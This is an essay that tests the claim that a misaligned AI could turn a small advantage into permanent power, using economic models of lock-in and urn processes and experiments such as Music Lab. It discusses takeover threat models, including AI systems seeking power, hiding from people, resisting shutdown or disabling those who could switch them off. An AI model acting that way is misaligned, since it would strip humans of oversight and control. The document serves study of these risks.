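# Increasing returns, path dependence and winner-take-all markets as precedents for AI power

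## The question and the concepts it uses

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence argue that a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its designers did not intend, could gain a little power and use it to gain more until humans permanently lost control. Economists and sociologists have long studied similar processes. A firm with many customers may find it easier to win the next one, and a famous scientist may get more credit than an unknown one for the same discovery. Such a lead sometimes lasts for decades and sometimes disappears within a few years. These findings offer a way to test the claim about AI.

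The claim is one step in a longer argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises, each conditional on those before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, hacking, military strategy), that make plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
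2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage above a trillion dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until nearly all humans are permanently powerless.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

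Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

Self-reinforcing power falls under the fifth premise. Evidence from markets has little bearing on the third and fourth, where much of the philosophical dispute lies. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) grants that power helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but most still wouldn't rob a bank if they could get away with it. The history of typewriters and software firms can't settle that disagreement. It becomes relevant once a system has begun to seek power, because Carlsmith thinks the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it is far from automatic.

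The argument also does not need a single winner. Carlsmith describes the report as "less focused than some" on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. Many AI systems of similar ability, competing and cooperating with one another, could exclude humans from power just as thoroughly. Chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run today, even though no single person or institution rules it.

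Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. But the article also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

### How an advantage feeds on itself

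An option has increasing returns if using or producing it becomes more worthwhile as more people do so. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can choose either side of the road. Each driver does better on the side that most others use, so once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody ends up on it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, has diminishing returns. It becomes more expensive as it spreads because builders run out of good places for dams.

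Some increasing returns arise on the supply side of a market, where making more of something makes it cheaper or better. Fixed costs are the simplest cause. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur 1996) puts the cost of the first disk of Microsoft Windows at $50 million and of each later disk at $3. The average cost of *n* disks is then roughly 50,000,000/*n* + 3 dollars, which is $53 for a firm that sells a million and $4 for a firm that sells fifty million. Learning by doing has a similar effect but depends on a producer's total output to date rather than this year's sales. Arthur's earlier paper gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real designs had spent time in the air. A rival that catches up in sales immediately removes the leader's fixed-cost advantage, but it may still be years behind in experience.

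Other advantages arise on the demand side, among users. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The economist Hal Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* uses the classic example of the fax machine, which would be useless if it were the only one in the world. Network effects can also be indirect. People don't benefit directly when a neighbour buys a DVD player, but studios release more films on disc as more people own players.

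A switching cost is what a user loses by moving from one product or supplier to another. Paul Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of closing an account at one bank and opening another elsewhere. A user who accepts that loss can switch without anyone else, but someone who leaves a network alone loses touch with everyone still on it. Firms know that customers will be hard to win from rivals later, so they compete for them early. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, list introductory offers and price wars among the ways firms do this, so customers may receive part of the later profit in advance.

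The difference between supply-side and demand-side advantages matters a good deal for AI. Network effects and switching costs strengthen a product through its users, but a system that has escaped its owners' control may have no willing users. Supply-side advantages could still help it. Carlsmith notes that extra computing power would let it run more copies of itself or train new systems. Demand-side advantages could also matter if the system keeps its users, and Carlsmith counts making humans more reliant on AI among the possible routes to power.

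Cumulative advantage is a wider idea from sociology: early success raises the chance of later success, regardless of merit. A novel displayed by the bookshop door sells more copies because of where it is, even if it is no better or cheaper than the novels at the back. Sociologists also call this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

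Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present preferences and costs. The width of railway track is an example. The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces the standard width, 4 feet 8½ inches, to coal tramways near Newcastle that the engineer George Stephenson happened to know. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually preferred a broader one.

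Lock-in is a state that small changes in incentives can no longer undo. On Arthur's island, once everyone drives on the right, a modest payment to individual drivers for using the left would change nothing. A large, coordinated push can undo it, as when Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in a single night in 1967. Lock-in in the economists' sense is therefore much weaker than the permanence in the claim about AI. Arthur wrote that "lock-in is not forever" and expected a locked-in technology to last only as long as the wave of technology it belonged to.

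### From a lead to dominance and back

A lead can grow as a difference or as a ratio, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one saver has $200,000 and another $100,000, and both earn 4% a year. The gap in dollars widens every year, but the richer saver always has exactly twice as much. If the bank instead pays 6% on the larger account and still 4% on the smaller, the ratio also grows, to almost three after twenty years. A lead is compounding when the ratio of leader to follower grows because the leader uses capability to build more capability. An AI developer whose systems speed up its research has a compounding lead only if its rivals' systems speed up their research by less.

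In a winner-take-all market, one or a few participants get most of the reward, even if they are only slightly better. The sprinter who wins an Olympic final by a hundredth of a second gets the sponsors. Varian (1998), in *Networks and Positive Feedback*, gives the contest between VHS and Betamax videotape as a commercial example. A small lead in such a market is very profitable, but it does not necessarily last. The sprinter, for example, has to win again next time.

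Dominance is a lasting lead large enough that rivals cannot overturn it by ordinary competition. A supermarket is dominant if it could outlast any newcomer in a price war, year after year, not merely if it has the most shoppers this Saturday. A decisive strategic advantage is stronger still and lets its holder dominate all others combined. Inside a company, a shareholder with 51% of the votes has something like it, but one with 30% does not, even if nobody else holds more than 5%. The term comes from writing on AI, where it refers to the whole world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the holder's surroundings, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now.

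Displacement is the loss of a leading position, whether or not the firm survives. WordStar once dominated word processing and Lotus dominated spreadsheets. Varian cites both as proof that market share alone does not guarantee that a firm will keep its lead.

In a self-correcting process, an inferior leader's share of new choices is smaller than its current market share, so it loses ground even without a dramatic challenge. For example, if a bank holds 60% of a town's accounts but only 40% of newcomers choose it because it pays poor interest, its share must gradually fall. Klemperer describes one reason this happens, which he calls the "fat-cat" effect. A firm with many captive customers earns more by charging them high prices than by attracting new ones, which leaves room for a cheaper entrant. Large shares therefore tend to shrink and small ones to grow. Switching costs can thus help a firm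 keep its existing customers while weakening its hold on the market.

The hazard rate measures how exposed a position is. It is the chance that a position still held is lost in the next period, as a light bulb that works today may fail this month. If the hazard in year *t* is *h*ₜ, the chance of holding on for *n* years is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

If leaders face a steady 10% hazard of losing their position each year, about 35% last a decade and about 0.5% last fifty years. For any to last forever, the hazard must not only fall but fall fast enough. If the yearly hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the position becomes safer every year, but the chance of lasting *n* years is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., half of all leaders last forever. Data showing that old leaders are safer than new ones would therefore not establish that any of them is permanently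 safe.

### Who holds the power

"AI power" can refer to power held by any of three parties. A company that sells AI has customers, revenue and influence over governments. People who control an AI system, whether executives, officials or plotters, may use it to rule over others. An AI system may also hold power itself. AI-held power is control over resources or decisions that a system exercises for its own aims, not on behalf of its owner. An assistant that pays a household's bills as instructed has no such power, however much money it handles. It would have a little if it secretly diverted some of that money to rent computers to keep itself running.

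Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes between the last two holders and describes three ways AI systems might disempower humans: they might exert illegitimate power over people (domination), deprive them of the means to build a decent life (incapacitation), or take over the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). The claim about permanent loss of control is mainly about disenfranchisement, and Bales finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems. A firm with 90% of the search engine market has not come close to causing any of the three. Studies of dominant firms measure a share of one market, in a society where others control the courts, armies and tax offices.

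Companies also consist of people. Staff can resign or talk to journalists, and owners can sell. Carlsmith accepts that a corporation can do things no individual can, but points out that human abilities still limit it and human values still guide it, in ways that would not apply to a corporation without humans. AI systems may also differ from people in their attitudes to risk. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that much of what keeps humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not restrain an artificial system. This is a conjecture about machines nobody has built, and Carlsmith expects strategically capable systems to avoid attempts that are likely to fail.

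Some differences between companies and AI systems favour companies. The law protects a company's property and enforces its contracts, and most people are content to let a successful firm go on trading. A misaligned AI system would have to hide or face people trying to switch it off. It might also meet opposition from other AI systems, including ones that work for humans. Evidence about companies could therefore overstate or understate an AI system's chances of gaining power, so each finding must be checked to see whether its cause would still operate.

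### Three questions for the evidence

The claim about AI holds only if three things are true in turn, and each has failed somewhere in the history of business.

A lead does not always grow. Prodigy was first into the US market for online services, which gave it an opportunity to extend its lead, but it did little to build up its subscriber base, and in 1996 Arthur described it as trailing its competitors.

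A growing lead can stop well short of dominance if the leader runs into a limit. A coffee planter who expands may extend a lead over the neighbours for a while, but eventually has to plant on worse land, and costs rise. For an AI system, the limits might be computing power or the time that physical experiments take. Bales describes how AI tools could help to build better AI tools, but allows that diminishing returns might undermine that loop too.

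Evidence from firms about whether dominance lasts needs particular care, because a dominant firm that loses its position usually loses it to another firm. When WordStar lost its market, typists did not go back to typewriters. Similarly, one AI system could displace another without any power returning to humans. High turnover among leading firms would therefore be reassuring about rule by a single AI system, but much less so about rule by AI systems as a group.

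For each question, past cases can show that a mechanism exists outside theory, roughly how strong it is, and what has stopped it. They cannot supply the probability that an AI system would succeed, because every past holder of power was a person or a group of people. For the same reason, a lack of precedent does not prove that an AI system could not succeed. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from history that a stronger newcomer typically "locks in a system that the less capable original agents cannot undo". Estimating how often this happens requires counting the strong newcomers that were driven out or absorbed as well as those that won, and selection bias is likely because the losers leave fewer records. Even a well-documented case applies to AI only where the same cause would operate. If a court order loosened a firm's grip on a market, for example,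 the case is evidence only about AI systems that a court could compel.

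## Mathematical models of how a lead becomes permanent

Economists knew about increasing returns for nearly a century before they could model them well. In 1890 Alfred Marshall considered an industry in which every firm's costs fall as it grows, and speculated that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". This did not settle which firm it would be. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur describes how he approached the problem in the 1980s. He modeled the market's growth as a process over time, subject to small random events, and worked out how those events affect its course. Four leading journals rejected his paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits the paper with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions, which economists had treated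 as a general rule.

### Two technologies and a queue of adopters

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when their old machine gives out. They must choose at once and they keep what they choose. Half of them, the R-adopters, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-adopters, prefer B. Their payoffs also depend on how many people have already chosen each technology, n_A and n_B:

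| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s measure what each earlier adopter adds to the payoff, so returns are increasing when both are positive. Each arrival in the queue is equally likely to be an R or an S. An observer knows everything in the table but not the order of the queue, which represents the "small events" of history, such as a sales visit that happened a week early.

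Let d be A's lead, n_A − n_B. An S-adopter gives up B for A when a_S + s·n_A exceeds b_S + s·n_B, which means

d > (b_S − a_S)/s.

Likewise, an R-adopter gives up A when B leads by more than (a_R − b_R)/r. While the lead stays between these two limits, everyone follows their own preference. Each R raises d by one and each S lowers it by one, so the lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair coin tosses. Beyond either limit, everyone chooses the leader, so the lead grows with every arrival. Mathematicians call such limits absorbing barriers. A random walk between two of them eventually hits one with probability one, after which one technology takes every new adopter.

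The chance that A wins comes from an old puzzle known as the gambler's ruin. Call the distance to the upper barrier U and the distance to the lower one L, and let P(d) be A's chance of winning when its lead is d. The next arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down, so P(d) is the average of P(d + 1) and P(d − 1). Only a straight line has that property. It must rise from 0 at the lower barrier to 1 at the upper one, which makes P(d) equal to (L + d)/(L + U). At the start d is zero and A's chance is L/(L + U). Putting in the two barriers gives

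P(A wins) = s(a_R − b_R) / [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)].

A is therefore more likely to win when its own supporters are stubborn and B's supporters are easily swayed by the number of adopters. A similar argument shows that the contest lasts L × U adoptions on average.

Suppose that a_R and b_S are both 11.9, that b_R and a_S are both 10, and that r and s are both 0.2. Each adopter then prefers one technology by 1.9, and each additional adopter in the lead offsets 0.2 of that, so the preference is gone at a lead of 9.5. Adopters come in whole numbers, so the market locks in at a lead of 10. This takes 100 adoptions on average, and the odds are even. Until then every arrival shifts A's chance by five percentage points, and after that no single arrival matters at all. If b_S falls to 10.9, S-adopters defect once A leads by 5, while B still needs a lead of 10. A now wins two times in three,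 and the average wait halves to 50. (The formula ignores the rounding to whole adopters and gives 68%.)

The average wait to reach the barrier grows faster than the barrier's distance. Puffert's *Path dependence* adapts a table from the 1989 article in which the preference is worth 2 and each adopter adds 0.1. The necessary lead is then about 20, twice as large as in the example above, but the average wait is about 400 adoptions, four times as long.

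Even odds also require the two types of adopter to be equally common. Arthur notes that the walk drifts if one type is more common. Chance decides the outcome when the split is close, but a modest majority usually outweighs it. In the example with both barriers at 10, A wins 98% of the time if 60% of arrivals are R-adopters, and 69% of the time if 52% are.

### Three kinds of returns

With diminishing returns, the same queue keeps the two technologies' shares nearly equal. If r and s are −0.2, each adopter makes a technology a little less attractive to the next. Once A leads by 10, even R-adopters prefer B, so the lead shrinks. The barriers now reflect the walk instead of absorbing it, and after 1,000 adoptions A's share must lie between 49.5% and 50.5%. With constant returns, where r and s are zero, nobody switches and the lead wanders freely, but its typical size grows only with the square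 root of the number of adopters. A typical lead is about 32 after 1,000 adoptions and about 100 after 10,000, which puts A's share about 1.6 percentage points from one half in the first case and half a point in the second.

Arthur compares the three cases on four properties. A process is efficient if, at every stage, the options people adopted have payoffs at least as high as those they passed over. It is flexible if an arbitrarily small tax or subsidy, introduced at any time, changes some later choice. It is predictable if someone who knows the payoffs can forecast the market shares with an error that shrinks to zero. It is ergodic if the shares end up the same whatever order people choose in.

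| Returns | Always efficient | Always flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Constant returns fail on flexibility because a tiny subsidy cannot outweigh a fixed preference of 1.9. Under increasing returns, the difficulty grows with time. When A's lead reaches 10, S-adopters prefer A by only 0.1, but each further adoption adds 0.2. A subsidy of 1 to anyone who chooses B would still work after four more adoptions but would be too small after the fifth. Arthur recommends acting early. He describes governments that want to keep two such technologies in balance as being on a razor-edge, because a small subsidy does nothing for the technology that has fallen behind and a large one can drive the leader out.

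The outcome can be inefficient even without randomness. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, all adopters are alike. Technology A yields 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B yields 4 plus 0.3 for each. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. But after 90 adoptions A yields 19, whereas B would have yielded 31 after as many.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 to Arthur's assumption that nobody owns or promotes the technologies. An owner of B who foresaw the payoffs could sell below cost at first and raise the price later. Compensating the first 20 adopters, by which point B's payoff would match that of an untried A, would cost 63 in total. After 90 adoptions, B's payoff to each newcomer would be 21 higher than A's, and the owner could charge for most of the difference. If the owner waited until A had 50 adopters,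 the total compensation needed would rise to about 207.

The usual reply is that no one has such a table at the start. Puffert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that Arthur's approach applies where people have to form expectations from limited information, and Paul David, who had argued in 1987 that lock-in might come before anyone knew what each path would yield. The disagreement is mostly about whether the wrong technology wins. Owners with money and foresight make a bad option less likely to win by luck, but they don't stop the market from settling on one option, and an owner of A could use the same methods. If the competitors can plan, the winner is more likely to be the one that planned best than the one favored by the order in which adopters happened to arrive.

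### When returns stop growing

Summaries of Arthur's result tend to omit an exception. He writes that if learning stops and returns level off, the situation gradually becomes like constant returns, and both technologies can share the market. More generally, the lead needed to make people switch may widen as the market grows. If it widens quickly enough, the actual lead, which follows a random walk, never reaches it.

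Suppose that each technology in the example stops improving once it has 30 adopters. An S-adopter's payoff from A then never exceeds 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16. Once B has 21 adopters, its payoff to S-adopters is 16.1, so they never have a reason to choose A. Likewise, R-adopters never have a reason to choose B once A has 21 adopters. A lead of 10 therefore locks the market in only if it appears within the first 50 adoptions, and a fair coin-toss walk reaches that lead in time only about 32% of the time. In the other 68% of cases, the two technologies split the market evenly and permanently, whereas lock-in was certain when returns could grow without limit.

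Levelling off also makes lock-in easier to reverse when it does happen. A's advantage over B for an S-adopter can never exceed 4.1, however many people use A, so a subsidy slightly above 4.1 would always revive B.

The effect on newcomers is larger still. With 100 adopters and unlimited returns, A is worth 11.9 + 0.2 × 100 = 31.9 to an R-adopter, and a third technology with no users has to beat that to win its first R-adopter. With 1,000 adopters the figure is 211.9. If returns stop growing after 30 adopters, the newcomer only has to beat 17.9, however many more users A gains. If ten people adopt A each year and the best untried technology is worth 10 now and 1 more each year, it overtakes A in eight years when returns are limited but falls further behind every year when they are unlimited. Lock-in is therefore permanent only if returns keep growing at least as fast as the alternatives improve.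 The model can't be used to determine whether an AI system's capability would keep growing in that way.

### The Pólya urn

Arthur's adopters respond to the difference in user numbers, so a lead of 10 matters as much among a million users as among fifty. In many settings people respond to shares instead. The standard model for this is the Pólya urn, which *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) uses as its basic example of cumulative advantage. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour.

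After two draws, the urn holds three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, each with a probability of one third. After any number of draws, every possible mixture is equally likely. Each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, so the share of red settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Early luck has a lasting effect, but a near-monopoly is rare. The chance that either colour ends up with more than 99% of the balls is 2%. On average, a colour with 60% of the balls gets 60% of the new ones, so its lead in balls grows but its share stays the same.

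A monopoly requires feedback that is stronger than proportional. Suppose the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black, and the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number. Red's chance is then 3,600/5,200, or 69%, which is above its present 60% share, so its share tends to rise. If the chance is instead proportional to the square root, red's chance is 55% and its share tends to fall towards one half. In *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) trace how monopoly emerges as feedback goes from weaker than proportional to stronger.

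To see why the exact condition holds, imagine that each colour grows by its own clock, and that a colour with *n* balls waits 1/*f*(*n*) minutes on average for the next one, where *f* is the strength of the feedback. If *f*(*n*) is *n*², the average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 minutes. A colour can therefore collect infinitely many balls in a finite time, and the first to do so leaves the other with a fixed number for ever. If *f*(*n*) is *n*, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit, so both colours keep growing. When the feedback is weaker than proportional but stronger than a square root, one colour eventually takes a permanent lead but does not dominate, because the two shares approach equality.

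In a more general urn, the chance of adding red can be any function of red's current share. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups discovered this version independently: Hill, Lane and Sudderth; Blum and Brennan in 1980; and Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski in 1983. In this version, a leader's share can settle below 100%. For example, a product will settle at 70% of the market if its share of new customers is higher than its market share when it has under 70%, and lower when it has more.

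None of these urn models allows new colours. Marengo and Zeppini call them "closed world" models in *The arrival of the new*, because all the competing options exist at the outset and no new ones arrive later to challenge them. The mathematician Fred Hoppe had added new colours in 1984 with a special black ball. Whenever someone draws it, they add a ball of an entirely new colour to the urn. This barely weakens the established colours' advantage, because there is only ever one black ball. After 999 draws, the chance of a new colour on the next draw is one in a thousand. In one simulation of 7,000 draws, a single colour ended up with more than half of the balls.

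Marengo and Zeppini then let innovation reinforce itself too. Each new colour has a randomly chosen fitness, and if this is at least average, the urn gains another black ball. In their simulations, stable periods alternated with bursts of novelty, and successful newcomers overtook the incumbents. Because they assumed that successful innovation leads to more innovation, the simulations cannot show how often real incumbents fall. They do show that a lead which looks permanent among a fixed set of options may last only because the set is fixed.

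### Expectations that decide the winner

In the models so far, people look only at what others have already done, but someone who buys into a network also cares about its future size. Katz and Shapiro (1985) build their model around this in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. Buyers first form expectations about the size of each firm's network. Firms then decide how much to produce, taking these expectations and each other's output as given. Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which the expectations come true.

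Buyers would pay different amounts for the product alone, up to a maximum of M, and all would pay the same extra amount, v(y), for a network they expect to have y members. Firms have no production costs. To sell z units in total, they must lower the price enough to attract the z-th keenest buyer, so each firm's price is M + v(y) − z.

Suppose two firms sell incompatible products, M is 12 and v(y) is 5 times the square root of y. If everyone expects the first firm to have 16 users (in thousands) and the second to have none, the first firm's best output is 16, at a price of 12 + 20 − 16 = 16. The second firm could sell only at a price of 12 + 0 − 16 = −4, so it stays out, and the expectations come true. If everyone expects each firm to have 9 users, both sell 9, at a price of 12 + 15 − 18 = 9, and the expectations also come true. A monopoly by the second firm is a third possibility. Only expectations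 differ among the three cases, since costs and tastes are the same. A firm with a reputation for winning therefore has an advantage before it has sold anything, and Katz and Shapiro suggest that this may explain IBM's rapid rise in personal computers.

In their model, expectations alone cannot sustain a monopoly; v(M) must also be at least M. Here v(12) is about 17.3, which exceeds 12, so a monopoly is possible. If the network effect were half as strong, v(12) would be about 8.7, and a second firm could profitably enter even though nobody expected it to.

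Compatibility reduces the possible outcomes to one. If users of either product can reach users of both, there is a single network and the firms sell equal amounts, about 12.2 each in the example. The former monopolist's profit falls from 256 to about 150, and the other firm's rises from zero to the same figure, so the former monopolist will resist compatibility and the other firm will want it. The weaker firm can sometimes achieve compatibility without permission, as Honeywell did in the 1960s when it wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software made for IBM's.

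The model covers a single period, and all buyers have the same expectations. It doesn't explain where those expectations come from or what would change them, and Katz and Shapiro call for models with many periods. A monopoly that rests on belief could last for decades, or it could collapse in a week if the belief changes. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds expectations to his framework and finds they can make lock-in worse, since people who foresee a winner join it sooner.

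### Concentration without accident

A market can also be very unequal without any feedback from past success, as the economist Sherwin Rosen showed in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). The inequality comes mainly from two conditions. Buyers regard a worse performer as a poor substitute for a better one, so two mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one. And a performer can serve a much larger audience at little additional cost, as with records or broadcasts.

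A simplified version shows how the second condition magnifies small differences. Suppose that a singer who is 1% better can charge 1% more per listener, and that every singer expands until the cost of reaching one more listener equals the price. If doubling the audience raises that cost by only 1%, the better singer gets twice as many listeners and slightly more than twice the income. For a dentist, limited time and fatigue make the cost of treating one more patient rise faster. If it rises in proportion to the number of patients, a dentist who is 1% better treats 1% more people and earns about 2% more.

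Past success gives a star no advantage in Rosen's model. If a singer appears tomorrow who is 1% better than the star, the audience switches to the new singer. The market is therefore highly concentrated but never locked in. The model leaves out switching costs, network effects and anything else that might let a leader survive after a better rival arrives. It also takes quality as given, so it excludes a compounding lead, in which the leader uses its income to improve its quality.

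Economists disagree about whether real stars fit this account. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, finds no agreement about how talent relates to success in the arts. Rosen held that stars are more talented than others, though by much less than their incomes suggest. Adler proposed in 1985 that stars could emerge even among equally talented artists, because people enjoy following artists their friends also know and discuss.

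Records of success cannot settle that dispute by themselves. Suppose a Pólya urn starts with one black ball and one red, and each success by an artist adds a black ball while each failure adds a red one. The chance of success is the share of black balls, so after two successes it is three in four, or 75%. Suppose instead that past success has no effect, and that each artist has a fixed success rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has succeeded in both of two attempts is probably good, and by Bayes' rule the chance of a third success is also 75%. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the two models give every possible sequence of successes and failures the same probability, so no statistical test on such records can tell them apart. They also show that any model of fixed talent has a path-dependent counterpart with identical statistics, and vice versa.

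The urn model and the talent model give different results only when someone intervenes. Adding three extra black balls to the urn raises the chance of later success, but if talent determines success, giving an artist three undeserved successes has no effect on later ones.

### Force

No one in these models can compel anyone else. Arthur's adopters choose the technology with the higher payoff, Katz and Shapiro's buyers can stay out of the market, and Rosen's listeners leave when they hear somebody better. In a Pólya urn, balls are added but never permanently removed. The losing technology in a locked-in market therefore still exists, at least as a design, and a large enough subsidy can bring it back.

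Force could make a lead either safer or more fragile than the models imply. In an urn model, a colour with no balls left can never be drawn again, so a leader that can destroy its rivals gains a permanence that no market share provides. But even a colour with 99 of the 100 balls loses its lead if somebody empties the urn. Similarly, people might switch off an AI system that was far ahead by every measure in these models, or the system might disable the people who could have switched it off.

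Expectations carry over from markets to contests of force more easily than the other mechanisms above. During a coup, many officers side with whichever faction they think will win, which helps it win. Such beliefs might help an AI system even if nobody wanted it in charge, and they might also help the people trying to stop it.

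## Experiments on whether success breeds success

A record of hits and flops cannot separate luck from talent, so researchers have to run experiments. They can start the same market several times and see whether the same products win, or give success to randomly chosen people and track what happens to them.

### One market, eight histories

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website that a Columbia University team used in 2004 and 2005 to start the same market many times. Its 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned each participant either to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs or to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how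 often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and nobody could see the counts in another world. A song's success would presumably be due to its appeal if it won in all eight worlds, but would be due in good part to luck if it won in some and flopped in others.

The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. This change had a large effect on what people played. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that a visitor to one of the worlds had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song in the first run and almost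 a 50% chance in the second. For a song in the middle of the ranking, the chance fell from about 7% to about 5%.

Visible popularity made success more unequal. The team measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. In the eight worlds, the coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the first run and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. It was 0.19 for the second run's independent listeners.

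It also made success harder to predict. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The differences between worlds were about 50% larger in the second run than in the first, although this increase was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

A song's appeal, measured by its share among independent listeners, still affected how well it did. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* quotes Watts on a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

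A third run assigned 2,930 participants, who were older and more international than before, to two worlds and an independent group. Success was about as unequal as before but easier to predict. Salganik and Watts suspect it was more predictable because participants in the worlds played 7.2 songs each, up from 3.5, so a good song was less likely to go unheard. Luck may therefore matter most when people try few of the options.

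In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts also tested whether a false reputation could sustain itself. In two worlds they let the download counts build up honestly for a while and then inverted the ranking, so that the most popular song swapped places and counts with the least popular, the second with the forty-seventh, and so on. The weaker songs then got more downloads than their appeal would have earned them, but the effect wore off. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist van de Rijt (2019) re-examined the 20 pairs in which the swap had promoted the less appealing song, and in every one the better song was regaining ground when the experiment ended. In one world, the song that had fallen from first place to last got 99 downloads from the second half of the participants, against 58 for the song that had replaced it. In the other world it got 75 against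 74.

### Success handed out at random

Nobody's income depended on Music Lab, but in 2014 van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published experiments on four working websites where people wanted money, status or political support. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy 2014) quotes their article at length. On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, the researchers chose 200 projects with no backers and donated to a random 100. On Epinions, which paid reviewers according to how useful readers found their reviews, they took 305 good reviews that nobody had rated and marked some of them "very helpful". They also gave an award to some of a group of 521 highly productive Wikipedia editors, and added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions on Change.org.

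University College London's press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), gives the following results:

| Site | Later success | With the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | At least one more donation | 70% | 39% |
| Epinions | "Very helpful" rating after two weeks | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | At least one more award in five months | 40% | 31% |
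| Change.org | At least one more signature | 66% | 52% |

The researchers chose the recipients at random, so talent cannot explain these gaps. On Kickstarter, the gift also more than doubled the average number of later donations, from 1.11 to 2.49.

Larger gifts had little additional effect. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects given nothing later attracted a donor, compared with 74% of those given 1% of their goal by one donor and 87% of those given 4% by four donors. The difference between one donor and four could have been due to chance. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the tenth adopter adds as much to a technology's appeal as the first, but on Kickstarter the first backer seems to have had most of the effect. The gifts made it easier to attract another donor, but, as van de Rijt later pointed out, they did not change how many projects reached their funding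 goal.

An early disadvantage can have even less lasting effect than an early advantage. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site. Comments that began with a fake positive vote attracted more positive votes. A fake negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out. Seeing other people's support can also discourage people from adding their own. According to *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns*, people gave less to late-stage campaigns if they could see what others had given, both on a real fundraising site and in two experiments with students.

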